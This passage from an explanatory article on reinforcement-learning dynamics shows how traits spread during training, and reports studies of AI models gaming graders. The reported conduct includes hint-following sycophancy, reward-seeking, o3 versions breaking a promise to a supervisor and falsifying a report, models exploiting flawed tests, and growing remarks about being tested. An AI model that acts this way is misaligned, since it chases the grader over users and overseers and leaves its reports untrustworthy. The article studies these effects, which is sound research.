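To connect this to rewards, imagine that each prompt has its own parameters and that a small step changes each response's probability in proportion to how far its reward lies above the prompt's average. Natural policy gradient works this way. With step size $\eta$,

$$\Delta T \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_y(r, s \mid x)\big].$$

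(Ordinary policy gradient also moves common responses more than rare ones, which changes how much a trait spreads.) Subtracting the same baseline from every reward for a prompt doesn't change this covariance, so absolute and centred scores give the same result.

Suppose a model solves an easy prompt 90 per cent of the time and a hard one 10 per cent of the time. It writes lists in 80 per cent of its responses to the easy prompt and 20 per cent of those to the hard one, and lists don't affect correctness on either prompt. The expected change in how often it writes lists is zero, because on each prompt the answers with lists score the same on average as those without. Someone looking only at the pooled data would expect training to make lists more common, since 74 per cent of correct answers contain a list but only 26 per cent of wrong ones do.

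How fast a trait spreads also depends on how common it already is. If a share $T$ of responses to a prompt show the trait, and they score $d$ higher than the others, the covariance is $T(1-T)d$. The trait grows about 25 times as fast when 50 per cent of responses show it as when 1 per cent do, and not at all when none do. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines how the starting model shapes reinforcement learning, including what it calls "rich-get-richer dynamics".

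A trait that doesn't affect the score can still drift by chance, as genes do in a small population and as the phrase "let me check" did in an earlier example. For a prompt that the model solves 95 per cent of the time, the standard deviation of these random pushes in groups of eight is about four times as large with absolute scores as with RLOO.

### How a trait crosses from one prompt to another

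Because a model uses the same parameters for every prompt, a trait that helps on one prompt can spread to others. Suppose the model guesses an answer first and works backwards from it in half of its responses to each of two prompts, one hard and one medium. Guessing first raises the success rate from 2 to 8 per cent on the hard prompt and lowers it from 53.5 to 46.5 per cent on the medium one.

With a separate parameter for each prompt, the model would learn to guess first on the hard prompt but not on the medium one. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of guessing first on both, the two effects are added together. The table shows the average push on that parameter with groups of eight.

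| Scheme | From the hard prompt | From the medium prompt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | +0.0150 | −0.0175 | −0.0025 |
| Group-centred | +0.0131 | −0.0153 | −0.0022 |
| Group-standardised | +0.0371 | −0.0325 | +0.0046 |

Guessing first lowers the score on the medium prompt more than it raises it on the hard one, so training on absolute or centred scores makes it rarer. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the hard prompt more weight, for the same reason that it produces the arcsine objective, and guessing first then spreads to both prompts. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation would not give the hard prompt this extra weight.

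Real networks share parameters in less tidy ways. For a small step along the gradient of the average reward $J$, the change in any trait is approximately

$$\Delta T \approx \eta\,\nabla_\theta T \cdot \nabla_\theta J.$$

An unrewarded trait spreads if the parameter changes that raise the reward also tend to make the trait more common. It can spread without appearing in the training responses, as when mathematics training weakens a model's refusals.

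### Following a user's hint

Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on a simulated policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. They gave every answer a hidden quality that determined its chance of a reward, and a trait that correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait spread when the correlation was positive and became rarer when it was negative. They drew quality independently for every answer, so answers with the trait differed in quality from other answers to the same prompt. The simulation did not include a trait that was common only on easy prompts.

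They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic such as $(36+22) \times 6$. Except in a control, each question came with a hint, for example that another person had suggested option D. The hints were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses per question.

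To measure sycophancy, Soubki and colleagues asked the model each of 512 test questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time. Their score is how often the model chose a particular wrong option when the hint suggested it, minus how often it chose that option when the hint suggested a different wrong option. The score is 0 if hints have no influence and 1 if the model always follows them.

The measure ended near zero in the control and when hints were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time. When hints were right half the time, one run in three ended up following almost every wrong hint. When they were right 75 or 90 per cent of the time, two runs in three did.

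A simple calculation accounts for the pattern. Let $q$ be the share of hints that are right and $m$ the model's success rate when it works out the answer itself. Following a right hint beats working it out by $1-m$, and following a wrong one loses by $m$. The model can't tell from the hint which kind it has, so the comparisons add up to

$$q(1-m) - (1-q)m = q - m.$$

Following hints therefore spreads as long as the hints are right more often than the model is. With four options, random guessing already succeeds 25 per cent of the time, so hints that are right 10 or 25 per cent of the time are no improvement. With better hints, the outcome depends on whether the model learns arithmetic before it comes to rely on them. The control reached 99 per cent accuracy on questions without hints, so the model could learn the arithmetic. But once a model follows every hint, all eight answers to a question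 are the same, so relative rewards give no training signal and can't teach it that working out the answer would do better. That may be why runs with the same settings ended so differently.

Following hints is also a slightly odd example of hitchhiking, because a good hint helps the model earn its reward, whereas the foxes' ears did nothing to make them tame. The habit is closer to a shortcut that does harm only when the hint is wrong.

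The equation tracked sycophancy closely. Averaged over the three runs in each condition, the final estimate was within 0.016 of the measured change. This checks the accounting more than it tests the equation's ability to forecast, because the calculation uses each response's probability both before and after the update. With exact probabilities, the two sides of the equation must agree, so the remaining gap comes from sampling. Soubki and colleagues say that predicting a whole run would need further assumptions about how the policy changes.

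### Features inside the network

In a third experiment, Soubki and colleagues followed traits in a model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many separate features, to track 15 features in a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model during 20 GRPO updates on grade-school mathematics. Before training, five of these features were more active in correct answers, five in wrong ones, and five were about equally active in both. The researchers trained only the layers above the one they measured, to keep the second term of the equation at zero.

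Features linked to correct answers generally became more active, and those linked to wrong answers generally became less active. Most of the change happened in the first three to five updates, although accuracy kept improving afterwards. The estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98.

The initial correlations predicted the direction of change but not its size. One possible reason is that Soubki and colleagues calculated them over pooled answers to 150 questions. A feature that is active on easy questions would have a high correlation even if it made no difference between answers to the same question. Correlations calculated within each question should better predict which features will spread.

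Soubki and colleagues suggest suppressing an unwanted trait by subtracting a penalty, $\lambda s(x,y)$, from the reward. Under GRPO, the strength of the suppression would not depend on $\lambda$ in a simple way, for the same reason that the effect of a length penalty doesn't depend simply on its size.

### Does varied training favour reward-seeking?

Training can favour a strategy that helps a little in every task over one that helps a lot in a single kind of task. Suppose a general strategy raises success by 2 percentage points in every training environment, and each environment also has its own trick that raises success by 10 points only there. If a fixed amount of training is divided equally among $N$ environments, the general strategy gains 2 points on average, while each trick gains $10/N$. With more than five environments, training reinforces the general strategy more strongly than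 any single trick, provided that what the model learns about the strategy in one environment carries over to the others.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, formalises this kind of reasoning as *trait selection decomposition*, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers verified the framework on several training pipelines and models. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

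A *reward-seeking* model tries to work out what the grader will reward and does that, instead of just doing the task. This could help with almost any task that has a grader. *Physics of RL* studies the idea in a toy model where each response is either reward-seeking or direct. In a single environment, reward-seeking becomes dominant if it scores better from the start, or if the model gets better at it quickly enough to overtake the direct approach. With many environments, progress in one carries over to similar ones. If reward-seeking has an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as direct skills do, it dominates once there are enough environments. This is true even if it was very rare at first, although more environments are needed the rarer it was.

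The post calls several of its own assumptions strong and unrealistic. For example, it assumes that getting better at solving a task directly doesn't help the model when it reasons about the grader first. If it did help, according to the post, reward-seeking would spread more easily. But a reward-seeker that does exactly what an honest solver does gets the same score, so the within-prompt covariance is zero. Reward-seeking can spread only if thinking about the grader raises the score on some prompts, such as coding tasks where the tests miss errors.

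### Measuring whether a model seeks reward

If the grader rewards what the developer intended, a reward-seeker and an honest model behave alike. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tell them apart by changing what the model believes. They train one copy of the model on invented documents in which the grader rewards one coding style, such as list comprehensions, and users prefer another, such as for-loops. They train a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows whose preference the model follows.

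The swap is needed because, in early tests with documents about only one party, models inferred that others wanted the same thing, so a model that served its users would also have adopted the grader's style. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one each to please the grader, the user and the developer. The method identified the right party in nearly every test, but on three of four sets of tasks the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader.

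They then applied the method to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and left out safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Preferences between the other parties changed little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents contained. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python problems, but smaller and less certain on ordinary agentic coding.

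In one honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite. The late version's honesty therefore depended mostly on what it believed the grader rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar contrast.

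Training that explicitly rewards cheating had a comparable effect in another model. Switching the grader's preference changed how often gpt-oss-120b used list comprehensions by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points in a version trained to exploit flawed tests. For Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the change rose only from 2 points to 15. These increases fit the covariance argument, since exploiting a flawed test scores higher than other answers to the same prompt.

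The rise in reward-seeking may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on the published versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the effect did not replicate. The two training runs differ in many ways, and reward-seeking might need more training, or tasks that reward it more.

A related trait did grow in Olmo. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* counts how often the model says it may be being tested. Such remarks were rare during pretraining, became common with supervised training, fell sharply with DPO and rose again with reinforcement learning. In a 32-billion-parameter version, about three more weeks of reinforcement learning on the same data roughly doubled them. This is compatible with vigji's result, because a model can notice a test without acting to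 please the grader.

The experiments on hints, internal features and reward-seeking did not compare relative with absolute scoring. Soubki and colleagues divided scores by the group's spread in all their experiments, while Højmark and colleagues and vigji compared earlier and later versions of a model. A trait that grew in these runs might have grown just as much with absolute scores.

Testing this on the hint task would take little compute, since the task uses a small model and only 100 updates. The difference would probably be modest. If the model works out 90 per cent of answers correctly and follows the hint in half of its responses, centred scores favour following the hint when more than 90 per cent of hints are right. Dividing by the spread lowers that threshold to 87 per cent with groups of eight and to 80 per cent with very large groups.
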